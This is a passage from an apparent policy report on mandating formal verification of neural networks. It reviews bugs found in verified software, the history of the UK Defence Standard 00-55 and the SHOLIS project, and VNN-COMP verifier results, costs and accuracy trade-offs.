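Other products had much more complete proofs than VIPER, and their records better show what a reader can infer from "verified". *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in a search that lasted more than eight months. Each system spreads its work over several servers and uses a protocol to keep them consistent. Such protocols are known to be hard to program correctly.

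| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when one arrived in several |
| Tools that run the verification | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications and test conditions | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not rule out carrying out the same request twice |
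| The proved protocols | 0 | None |

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of code to switch off the part that discards duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew of the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour did not require the program to discard duplicates. A buyer with a different definition could easily have misunderstood the claim that IronFleet was verified.

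Safety engineers argued about how to report the result. In the mailing-list thread *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Faria (2017) objected that quoting the bugs without mentioning that none were found in the protocols could mislead. Jones (2017) answered that the verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other methods for the same money.

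Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, which suggests that the proofs had prevented some errors. But those 12 were only about 2 per cent of the bugs in the sample. The unverified systems were also larger than the verified ones and had many more users, so the comparison is rough.

CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, shows the same division more sharply. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and CompCert's developers proved that most of the translation preserves the program's behaviour. Researchers tested CompCert and ten other C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 300 bugs in total.

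Researchers found six bugs in CompCert's front end, which the compiler's proof did not then cover. All six produced wrong results. In one, the compiler evaluated −1 ≤ 1 as false because it treated both numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. Two more bugs arose because the formal model of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, caught the resulting errors.

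The testers found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers, where a compiler rearranges the program to make it faster, but none in those stages of CompCert. By early 2011 they had tested its development version for about six years of processor time without finding a program that it translated wrongly. A comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* mentions later tests that did find missing cases in the final stage, but these made the compiler stop with an error message instead of producing bad code. CompCert has since had a few bugs that could produce wrong code without warning, in parts that its proof assumes are correct.

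WPA2, the security standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, failed because the property proved about it was not enough to keep traffic private. When a laptop joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. Researchers had proved that an eavesdropper could not learn this key, but in 2017 others showed that an attacker could often read the traffic anyway.

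The laptop starts using the key after the third message and numbers its packets from then on. The key and the packet number together determine a stream of bits k, and the laptop combines k with the packet m by an operation called exclusive-or (⊕). If the fourth message never arrives, the access point sends the third again. Many devices responded by installing the same key a second time and restarting the numbering. An attacker who blocked the fourth message could therefore make a device encrypt two packets, m₁ and m₂, with the same k. Combining the two encrypted packets cancels it out:

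(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

An attacker who can guess one packet, such as a standard greeting, can then work out the other. The earlier proof was still correct, since the attacker never learns the key, but it did not require devices to install each key only once.

In all these cases the proved parts held up well, and most of the failures were in assumptions, specifications or the boundary with unproved code. For a neural network, that boundary includes the code that resizes a camera image before the network receives it and the code that turns the network's output into a steering command. A regulator should expect testers to concentrate on that boundary.

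The good record of formally proved parts of software carries over only partly to neural networks. CompCert's theorem covers every program the compiler accepts and nearly everything a user wants from a translation. A certificate of local robustness establishes far less, so someone who has learned from CompCert to trust verified software could easily trust a verified image classifier too much.

### Confidence without knowledge

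Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted, raising people's confidence without adding to what they know. They find it in daily safety work as well as in the history of accidents.

Probability theory gives a way to measure it. After a system passes a check, the odds that it is correct are

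(odds before the check) × P(pass | correct) / P(pass | faulty).

If a tool passes 90 per cent of correct programs and 1 per cent of faulty ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 90. When IronFleet's prover crashed, the build tool passed every program, including ones that asserted a contradiction. A pass then left those odds unchanged, so a developer who took it as a proof had false assurance.

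The ratio also depends on the hazard being considered. If networks that fail to detect children in the rain receive robustness certificates about as often as networks that do detect them, the ratio for that hazard is close to 1, even if every certificate is sound.

There is some reason to doubt opponents of a rule when they predict false assurance. Sandman (2018), a specialist in risk communication, kept a file for decades of articles in which experts warned that a precaution they disliked would give people a "false sense of security". But Sandman came to take the danger more seriously, because people also take every precaution as a sign that they are safer and that other precautions may be unnecessary. False assurance follows when people feel more protected by a precaution than they are.

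VIPER's press coverage fits that description, but it does not show how engineers choose safeguards. To test this, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same evidence about a network, describe the network as "formally verified" to only one group, and compare which other checks each group was willing to drop. If the group that heard the phrase dropped many more checks, the result would support Cullen and colleagues' fear that deployers treat certificates as guarantees.

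### Rules on advertising and conformity marks

The US Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim, such as that a product is "verified", before they make it. If they cite a particular kind of support, with words such as "tests prove", they must have at least that support. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises a "mathematically proved" network needs a proof, not just good test results.

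The Commission also considers an advertisement's overall impression on its intended audience. A company could therefore deceive customers with a true statement about a narrow property by presenting it as a promise of safety. EU consumer law similarly covers accurate information presented in a misleading way, and bans using a quality mark without authorisation. A separate EU directive on misleading advertising protects businesses, which are more likely than consumers to buy a flight controller.

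The CE mark is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets the EU requirements that apply to it. The AI Act will require one on high-risk systems. Manufacturers may not use any other mark to attest to that conformity, but they can add marks that do not obscure the CE mark or confuse people about its meaning. A private "formally verified" label could be lawful if it met those conditions. The CE mark would not show that anyone had proved anything about the network, because the Act does not require a proof.

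These general rules do not define "formally verified", so a court would face much the same problem as it would have in Charter's case. A standard could help by reserving the phrase for claims that state the property, the input set, the assumptions and the parts of the product the proof leaves out. Cohn asked for most of this in 1989, and the illustrative clause for small networks would require a record of it.

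Under such a rule, a supplier could not sell a camera system as having "formally verified perception". It could write that a named verifier had proved that, for 60 per cent of 10,000 test images, the label stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 8/255 and the computer makes no rounding errors. It would have to add that the proof does not cover rain, fog or rotated images, and does not show that the labels are correct.

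## What happened when earlier standards required formal methods

Supporters of mandatory formal verification hope it would make developers more rigorous and create a market for verification tools, and do both better than research grants have. Britain's Ministry of Defence had such a rule for conventional software from 1991 to 2005, when its Defence Standard 00-55 required formal methods for safety-critical software in military equipment.

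### Defence Standard 00-55

The ministry was already working on the standard in the early 1980s (Tierney, 1991, *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*). In April 1989 a minister told Parliament that no adequate standard existed for safety-related software in defence equipment, so the ministry had to write one (Hansard, 1989). Asked that month whether formal methods would be mandatory, the minister replied that consultation would determine to what extent they would be (Hansard, 1989).

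The draft, published in May 1989, required developers to specify and verify safety-critical software formally, and several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw it, as Jones and Thomas (2020) report in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*. The draft asked for formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code. Suppliers objected that the technology of the time could not deliver this level of formality.

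Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, recalls the launch of the interim version at RSRE, the laboratory that designed VIPER. Industry representatives said one after another that the standard could not work, but offered no alternative. Amey suspects that managers had taken advice from their best programmers, whose reputations depended on coping with the existing methods. Amey worked for Praxis, a company that sold formal methods, so this is one side's account. Tierney describes the standard as a forum for the fears and aspirations of the whole field, which suggests that people were arguing about the future of their profession as well as the standard's text.

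The ministry went ahead and issued the interim standard, 00-55, in April 1991. The full version, issued in 1997, kept the requirement. In January 2005 the ministry released Issue 3 of a companion standard, 00-56, which was goal-based and relied on safety cases. It declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005.

Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, says the main advantage of the change is flexibility, especially for systems that contain off-the-shelf components. A supplier who buys an operating system often has neither its source code nor a formal specification, and so can't prove that the code meets the specification. A developer who rents access to another company's neural network has a similar problem, because the owner keeps the weights. McDermid, in *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards*, says the ministry had also heard suggestions for change from companies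 that had used its standards.

Hamilton expected the new approach to be challenging because suppliers and buyers would need new skills in making and judging safety claims. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) reports that people expected 00-56 to provide guidance on developing and buying safety-related software, but several attempts to produce that guidance fell short. The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry needed clarity and consistency when it bought software, so it eventually decided to reissue 00-55.

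Jones and Thomas report that the reissued standard now recommends civil standards such as the aviation guidance DO-178 and IEC 61508. The ministry still maintains 00-56, and its guidance on compliance reached a sixth issue in October 2023.

The ministry found the mandate too rigid for systems assembled from bought components, and goals alone gave suppliers too little guidance. This history supports a rule that sets goals and gives detailed guidance on when a proof is the right evidence.

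### A system built under the mandate

The best evidence about the mandate's effect on rigour comes from SHOLIS, a system that advises a ship's crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings of wind and other conditions with stored limits for each type of helicopter, and sounds an alarm if conditions exceed those limits. The ministry made the interim standard mandatory for the project, which began in 1993. The developers believed SHOLIS was the first system completed under the 1991 version.

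Praxis wrote the software, as King, Hammond and colleagues describe in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* The engineers wrote a specification of about 300 pages in English and Z, a notation based on set theory. They wrote the code in SPARK, which restricts the programming language Ada to make proofs possible. Then they did two kinds of proof.

The specification proofs, about 150 of them filling 500 pages, looked for mistakes before anyone relied on the specification. Most involved working out when an operation is possible at all. As a simple illustration, suppose a button increases a stored value x by 1, and x must always stay between 0 and 99. The operation is possible only if

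x + 1 ≤ 99, or x ≤ 98.

If the engineer believes the button will always work, the attempted proof fails at x = 99 and reveals a missing case. Proofs of this kind exposed 32 faults in SHOLIS, including 11 contradictions and seven missing cases. The engineers also proved that the system would warn when conditions were outside the limits and stay silent when they were inside. A false alarm could also be dangerous, because it could prevent a helicopter from landing safely.

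The code proofs linked the program to the specification. For each critical procedure, an engineer wrote down what had to be true before it ran and what it had to achieve, and a tool turned these statements into logical conditions to prove. Of about 9,000 conditions, 3,100 concerned the program's functions and safety properties, and 5,900 concerned run-time errors such as division by zero. The tools proved 76 per cent automatically. Engineers proved nearly all the rest with an interactive program and justified a few informally.

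The whole project took 19 person-years, and the team recorded about 330 faults. The table shows the stages whose main purpose was to find them.

| Stage, in rough order | Share of all faults found | Share of all effort | Percentage of faults per 1% of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification proof | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Unit testing | 15.75% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration testing | 1.25% | 1% | 1.3 |
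| Code proof | 5.25% | 4.5% | 1.2 |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance testing | 1.25% | 1.5% | 0.8 |

Specification proof and unit testing each found just over 50 faults, but the proofs took about half a person-year and the unit tests took nearly five person-years. In an earlier paper, *The Value of Verification*, the same engineers gave slightly different percentages, but specification proof still came first and system validation second.

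These figures don't show how well each method would do alone, because each stage could find only the faults that earlier stages had left. Specification proof had an advantage because it came first, although two teams had already reviewed the specification. While the provers worked, an independent team within Praxis studied the same document and wrote roughly 300 pages of system tests from it. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. This comparison is much fairer than the table, although people writing tests aren't mainly looking for faults in the specification.

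The team had done much of the unit testing before most of the code proofs began, which left fewer faults for code proof to find. King and colleagues checked a few of the faults that unit testing had found and confirmed that code proof would have caught them. But the proofs could not have caught the faults that testing found in two small, critical calculations, because SPARK's mathematical model did not cover rounding precisely enough. Rounding causes the same kind of gap in proofs about neural networks.

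In the table, a trivial fault counts the same as a dangerous one, and King and colleagues had not analysed severity. Most of the faults found by code proof were run-time errors that would occur only in unlikely circumstances, whereas unit and integration testing found several that could have appeared in realistic use. Code proof did find one clearly serious fault. The attempted proof revealed a way to break a safety property, and a developer then reproduced the failure on the test equipment by pressing a few buttons.

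The mandate probably made this project more rigorous. King and colleagues write that they would have written the Z specification anyway, but that most of their earlier projects with Z had included no proofs. Without the standard, the project might therefore have skipped the Z proofs, the most productive stage in the table. Amey reports that no errors had appeared in sea trials or early use. A few problems emerged late, and those found in acceptance testing involved requirements that the formal specification did not cover, such as one that the system keep working while someone replaced its circuit boards.

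SHOLIS is much weaker evidence of how a mandate affects a reluctant supplier, because Praxis specialised in formal methods and the four engineers who did the proofs had years of experience with them. The software was also a single program running on one processor, and King and colleagues doubted that proof would have achieved as much on a system spread over many computers. Amey wrote in 2004, after 13 years of the mandate, that the software industry had largely rejected formal methods.

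The proofs also received little outside scrutiny. The independent Praxis team reviewed them, but King and colleagues report that the customer did not inspect any. Supporters of proofs say that a regulator can check them easily, but this is an advantage only if the regulator does check them.

### Proof after the fact at Sizewell B

Sizewell B was the first British nuclear power station whose main protection system relied on programmable computers. The American company Westinghouse had written the software, about 100,000 lines of code, without a formal specification. The nuclear regulator then decided that it had to be formally verified.

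Jones and Thomas report that the analysts had to translate two specification documents into mathematics by hand. They also had to write a program to translate the code into a form that their analysis tool, MALPAS, could read. The work lasted from January 1989 to 1993 and cost £7 million, and the team grew to more than 80 people. The operator later attributed the high cost largely to the hand translation, and concluded that developers should plan for this kind of analysis during design wherever possible.

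| | SHOLIS | Sizewell B |
|---|---|---|
| When formal work began | Before coding | After the developer had written the software without a formal specification |
| Code | About 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements | About 100,000 lines |
| People | Four did the proofs | Team grew to more than 80 |
| Formal verification effort | About 1.3 person-years | About four years, £7 million |

The difference in the amount of code is too small to explain the difference in effort. The languages, tools and aims also differed, so the table does not isolate the effect of starting late. But another project suggests that a late start causes trouble even with the right tools. Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK* describes a control system whose developers chose SPARK to satisfy regulatory requirements. They wrote and tested the code in ordinary Ada and planned to convert it to SPARK later.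 The automatically generated code broke some of SPARK's rules, so they had to change it late in the project. Progress slowed, and the integrated system did not meet its requirements.

A neural network that is trained in the ordinary way and then given to a verifier resembles the Sizewell B software, because neither was designed with a proof in mind. Unlike that software, the network doesn't have to be translated first, since a verifier can read its weights directly, but someone still has to write down the property to be checked.

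Developers can make a network more like SHOLIS by choosing the property first and training the network to satisfy it in a form the verifier can prove. Such training made verification far faster for the navigation robot in the 2026 closed-loop competition. A standard could encourage this approach by requiring developers to record the property before they train the final network. A standard that required a proof only at the end could recreate the conditions that made Sizewell B expensive.

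### Where formal methods stayed optional

The functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends formal methods for software at its highest safety integrity level, SIL 4. A function at this level that operates continuously may fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours. Testing alone cannot realistically confirm a rate that low, yet formal methods remain optional. Jones and Thomas write that when the standard came up for revision, major European companies "repeatedly frustrated attempts" to make them mandatory at SIL 4.

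Jones and Thomas do not explain why the companies resisted, and both consider formal methods essential for high-quality software. The companies may have wanted to avoid the expense, or may have had good evidence that other methods worked. Either way, anyone proposing a mandate for neural networks should expect similar resistance, since companies help write the standards they must follow.

Companies can also be nervous about offering optional proofs. NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, was considering a contract with Altran UK (formerly Praxis) for a new system called iFACTS. Thomas, who had founded Praxis, was at a meeting where someone objected that if NATS gave its regulator formal proofs as evidence of safety, the regulator might always demand evidence that strong.

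NATS awarded the contract anyway, and Altran delivered the system using Z and SPARK. The remark is only one comment at one meeting, but it points to a real weakness of voluntary schemes. A company that offers better evidence than the rules require may raise the standard for its own next product. A fixed requirement removes that worry for the products it covers, because the company must supply the proof either way. For other products, a regulator could reassure companies by stating in advance that a voluntary proof will not create a new minimum.

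Voluntary use can also fade. IBM worked with Oxford University from the early 1980s until 1993 to apply Z to CICS, a widely used transaction-processing system. The results were strongly positive, and the work won a Queen's Award in 1992. But when several of the researchers met in 2011, they found little trace of Z at the IBM laboratory. Jones and Thomas attribute this to supporters moving to other jobs and less enthusiastic managers choosing the methods for later versions. A mandate could have kept Z in use, though perhaps only as a formality if nobody in charge believed in it.

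American security standards called for formal methods at their highest level, which was optional. In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense's "Orange Book" graded computer systems from D up to A1. A1 required no more security features than B3, the class below, but the developer also had to specify the design formally and show, with formal techniques where possible, that it matched a formal model of the security policy. The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, has seven levels of assurance, and the highest, EAL7, calls for a formally verified design.

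Developers took only a handful of products to A1, and few have reached EAL7. These low numbers show that a top grade attracts little investment unless buyers insist on it. Because buyers could accept a lower grade, the numbers don't show what would have happened if the top grade had been compulsory. An optional "formally verified" grade for neural networks could easily attract little investment too.

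### Whether the mandate improved the tools

SPARK's history is well documented, so it can be used to test the claim that a mandate improves tools. Researchers at RSRE and Southampton University developed the underlying methods for analysing programs, and the Southampton team defined SPARK in 1987, two years before the draft standard. Defence research money helped to create the tools before there was a requirement to use them.

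Chapman writes that SHOLIS revealed many ways to improve the SPARK Examiner, the tool that analyses code and generates the conditions to prove, and that later releases included many of the changes. One problem was the length of a full statement of what a procedure had to achieve. The statement for one SHOLIS procedure ran to 315 lines, and the one for the program's scheduler would have been at least ten times as long. The team proved only selected safety properties at that level. A later release of the tools helped by letting engineers reason about many variables as if they were one.

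The developers also collected true conditions that the tools had failed to prove automatically. In slides on the proof tools, Altran Praxis describes looking for patterns among such conditions from SHOLIS and Tokeneer, and using those patterns to choose improvements. Tokeneer was an experimental security system that the US National Security Agency commissioned to find out whether formal methods were practical. No mandate covered it, so a paid demonstration helped improve the tools in the same way as a compulsory project.

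The improvement over the following two decades was large.

| System | Conditions | Proved automatically |
|---|---|---|
| SHOLIS, all conditions | About 9,000 | 76% |
| SHOLIS, run-time errors only | About 5,900 | 84% |
| iFACTS, crashes and undefined behaviour | 152,927 | 98.8% |

The iFACTS figures come from Chapman (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 16*. Supplying the tools with extra facts dealt with another 1,701 conditions, and people reviewed the remaining 200 by hand. According to a message from Chapman quoted by Peter (2015), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 5*, these proofs established only that the program would not crash or behave in an undefined way. The fair comparison is therefore with the 84 per cent. Even on that comparison, the share left for people fell from 16 per cent to just over 1 per cent. However, the programs were different, and engineers may have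 written iFACTS in a way that made the proofs easier.

Proofs also became much faster. In 1996, some of the larger parts of SHOLIS took the prover a night or a whole weekend. By 2016, the entire proof took a few minutes, according to Chapman (2016), in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*. Much of this came from better hardware. The SHOLIS team of about eight people shared a single server, and by 2000 Chapman was reporting that computing resources had grown about a hundredfold.

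Other progress came from general research. Jackson and Passmore gave SPARK conditions to several solvers built for a wide range of logical problems. These solvers proved nearly everything that Praxis's own prover did, and sometimes more. Later versions of SPARK used such solvers.

Commercial demand also played a part. Lockheed used SPARK for the main computer of its C130J transport aircraft, under aviation guidance that did not require formal proofs. Praxis built a security system for smart cards to meet E6, the top level of a European security scheme, which required a programming language in which every statement had an unambiguous meaning. Chapman, whose employer sold SPARK, thought SPARK was almost certainly the only industrial language that qualified. If he was right, E6 created a market for SPARK even though it didn't name the language.

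The mandate therefore helped the tools mainly by supplying one large, difficult project. It did not create them, and they kept improving after the ministry withdrew it. SHOLIS was especially useful because Praxis both wrote the system and owned the tools, so its engineers could report every failed proof to colleagues who could fix the cause. A mandate for neural networks would not automatically produce this feedback, since most developers do not make their own verifiers and may want to keep their networks secret. A standard could help by requiring developers to share failed verification problems with toolmakers, with confidential details removed.

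### How neural networks differ

The strongest result from SHOLIS does not carry over well to neural networks. Specification proof did so well because engineers had to read hundreds of pages closely enough to reason about them. For at least ten of the 32 faults described above, the calculation came out as expected, but the engineer noticed while working through it that the specification was wrong. An automatic verifier that checks a one-line property does not require anyone to reason this carefully.

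Most of the SHOLIS specification proofs also have no counterpart for a network. Those proofs can reveal cases where a formal specification allows no valid result, whereas a network returns an output for every input of the right size, including inputs its developers never considered. Engineers could still check whether the properties they have written contradict each other or leave some situations uncovered, and a standard could require this check before verification starts.

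Code proofs depend on dividing the program into small parts. An engineer can prove one SHOLIS procedure correct, then rely on that result when proving the procedures that call it. This is a large part of why the tools could handle 9,000 conditions. Nobody designs the layers of a neural network to do separate, meaningful jobs, so engineers usually have no comparable specification to prove for each layer. Verifiers have to rely on numerical bounds and case splitting instead.

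Failed proofs are also less informative for neural networks. On SHOLIS, at least one engineer learned most from the conditions that the tools could not prove automatically, because studying them revealed why the code worked or where it was wrong. A counterexample for a neural network shows an input that causes a failure, but not which weights to change. Retraining may fix that failure but introduce others.

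Unlike most drafters of AI standards, the ministry was also buying the equipment, so it could write the requirement into a contract and pay a willing specialist to meet it. A general standard would apply to companies that sell to many customers and have to recover the expense in their prices. The closest equivalent would be a government that required proofs for the neural networks it bought, starting with small controllers in its own vehicles and aircraft.

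## What verification costs and what it displaces

The price of compulsory proofs depends first on what verifiers can do, whether a government buyer or a company's customers pay it. The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Each problem consists of one network, one property and a time limit, and all tools run on cloud machines of equal cost. Entrants vote on the sets of problems, called benchmarks. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the entrants choose it, and the extended track if at least one does.

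| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that entered | 8, of which one withdrew | 11 |
| Regular and extended benchmarks | 16 and 9 | 24 and 6 |
| Problems in the regular track | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Settled by the winner, α,β-CROWN | 2,575 (95.4%) | 3,164 (93.8%) |
| Properties it proved | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| Properties it disproved | 1,082 | 1,182 |

These percentages do not predict how often a company would get the proof it needs. Over a third of the winner's answers in 2026 were counterexamples, which would leave a developer with a network to fix. Nearly a third of the problems came from one benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, each with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without that benchmark, the winner's share in 2026 falls to 90.9 per cent. Other benchmarks are harder than ordinary work because their designers removed the properties that a quick method could prove.

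The time limits were also short, averaging about 2 minutes 20 seconds per problem in 2026, whereas a manufacturer could let a verifier run for days. More time does not always help, though. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties of image classifiers. It timed out on 2,994 of them, which together took more than 800 hours of computing.

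### Wrong answers that nobody can detect

With 10 points for a correct answer and a penalty of 150 for a wrong one, a tool that reports a proof with a probability p of being right gains on average only if

10p − 150(1 − p) > 0, or p > 93.75%.

This assumes that the organisers catch every false proof, which they can't. Most problems have no known answer, so a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. If the organisers caught only half of all false proofs, guessing would raise a tool's expected score whenever the guess was more than 87.5 per cent likely to be right.

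The 2025 results show that tools can earn points for "proving" false properties. Kaulen and colleagues scored the tools twice because rounding made some counterexamples that worked on one computer fail on another. The first scoring allowed no rounding error when checking a counterexample, and the second allowed an error of one millionth. All 50 properties in one benchmark, a version of SoundnessBench, were false. Under the first scoring, CORA still earned points for "proving" 18 of them and NeuralSAT for 12. Under the second, their totals of wrong answers rose by the same numbers.

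A third tool, NNV, reported proofs for 190 of 200 properties on an image benchmark and came first under the strict scoring. With the small tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong answers, and its score on the benchmark fell to zero.

The organisers of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, tightened the rules for 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the regular track, and the tools in second and third place gave none. NeuralSAT gave 94. A new tool called Agate gave 955, largely because of a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. These totals include both invalid counterexamples and false proofs.

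Some reported proofs are still doubtful. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of two small vision transformers, while no other tool reported more than 123. The benchmark excluded images for which a strong attack could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT may have been right, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. A regulator should therefore not treat a good competition score as evidence that a particular proof is correct. In the long term, the organisers want to make tools supply proofs that a separate program can check.

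### Progress without a mandate

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017, although no AI standard requires their use. The ten ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days to check, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network within a limit of 116 seconds per combination, including the property about large vertical separation that Reluplex had not settled. α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds.

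Recent progress on harder networks is less even.

| Share of problems that α,β-CROWN settled | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of small photograph | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Simplified object detector | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Networks that plan electricity flows | 91.3% | 98.6% |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of photograph | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Small vision transformers | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 95.6% | 80.0% |

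Small differences between years mean little because some benchmarks use new problems each year. The drop for traffic signs may be due to the stricter check on counterexamples, since α,β-CROWN proved none of the traffic-sign properties in either year.

American research agencies, a German one and a few corporate sponsors supported the 2026 competition. One sponsor, MathWorks, already offers α,β-CROWN to engineers who use MATLAB, as its *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* describes. This weakens the argument that only a mandate can create good tools. A mandate might still change which problems toolmakers work on, because the entrants currently choose which benchmarks count, and most entrants are researchers rather than manufacturers.

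### What kinds of network fit

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties in 2026. Some allow changes to a single pixel, and others allow changes to all the pixels.

Networks in current products can be far larger. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1, an open model for self-driving car research, has about 10 billion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as VGG-16. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16.

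The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, however. Several tools settled every problem in a benchmark whose networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Most tools struggled with the vision transformers, which have at most 76,000 parameters. GPT-3, also a transformer, has more than two million times as many.

Researchers often have to redesign a network before a verifier can handle it. The networks in the transformer benchmark have only two or three layers, with one of the standard operations replaced, and they classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly. For the object detector, researchers replaced the main part of a well-known design with a much smaller network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. For a database index, they merged a tree of small networks into one larger network, because verifiers could not easily handle the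 switch from one to the next. A company that had to supply a proof might make similar changes to its product, whether or not they made it safer.

Small controllers are much better suited to proof. One benchmark, cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six physical quantities and includes a second network that marks some states as safe. The property to be proved is that every state marked safe obeys the safety limits and leads to a next state that is also marked safe. If this holds and the model of the machine's motion is right, a machine that starts in a state marked safe will obey the limits indefinitely. Checking for this closed-loop guarantee took very little computing. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and disproving six, with an average time limit of about 90 seconds.

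### Accuracy and staff

Training a network to be verifiable usually reduces its ordinary accuracy. Kaulen's six image classifiers show the current trade-off. Four sort small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and two sort those from TinyImageNet into 200.

| Images and certified radius | Network | Correct | Correct and certified | No answer in 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
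| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

An ordinary network of moderate size gets about 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images right, so certified training lowers accuracy by about 10 percentage points at the smaller radius and nearly 40 at the larger one. It gives real protection in return for part of that loss, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 8/255 can fool an ordinary network on almost any image.

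Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary network is right on 95 per cent of normal images and no attacked ones. The standard-width network trained for a radius of 8/255 is right on 57 per cent of normal images and at least 35 per cent of attacked ones. If all mistakes are equally bad and the trained network gets only the certified 35 per cent of attacked images right, it makes fewer mistakes than the ordinary network only when more than about 52 per cent of images are attacked. At a radius of 2/255, the threshold is about 15 per cent. For a car's camera, where attacks are rare and ordinary mistakes can kill, a rule that pushed developers towards such training could easily do harm.

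The wide network at 2/255 is more accurate than the narrower one but has a lower certified share, partly because the verifier gave no answer for 14 per cent of images. With unlimited time, the verifier could certify anywhere from 60 to 75 per cent of images for the wide network and 66 to 73 per cent for the narrower one. A standard that required 65 per cent would accept the narrower network and reject the wide one, although the wide one might be more robust.

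These losses mainly affect networks that process images. The developers of the ACAS Xu networks did not train them for verification, but today's tools can still prove or disprove all ten properties.

Skilled staff may cost more than computing. If every run in VNN-COMP's regular track used its full time limit, the total would be 132 hours, or a few hundred dollars of rented computing for each tool. Running a verifier well takes expertise. Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, partly to see how much people without that expertise could achieve. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, and gave 14 wrong answers. The field is also small. According to its website, VNN-COMP has had just over 50 participants in eight years, so a broad mandate would probably leave many companies competing for few specialists.

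### Whether AI makes proofs cheaper

AI has already reduced the work needed to build a verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It came second in 2026, settling 3,108 problems in the regular track and giving no wrong answers there. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh. This suggests that experts can now build good tools much faster, but it does not show that a beginner could do the same, because Bak is an expert.

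AI can also write very long proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that the company's AI, Claude, had helped find it. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

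Programmers are trying to use the same ability to make software more reliable. *Vibe Coding Needs Vibe Reasoning* (Mitchell and Shaaban, 2025) argues for combining AI-written code with formal verification, because developers who let AI write their programs report security problems and code that needs repeated rewriting. *Provably-Correct Vibe Coding* (GasStationManager, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI tries to produce a Lean program with a proof that the program meets it.

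These successes carry over only partly to neural networks. In slides from the Topos Institute (2025), Matthew Daggitt divides a proof about a machine that contains a network into three steps. The warehouse vehicle can illustrate them:

1. Prove that the vehicle stops in time if its commanded speed never exceeds 2 metres per second when an obstacle is 2 to 3 metres away.
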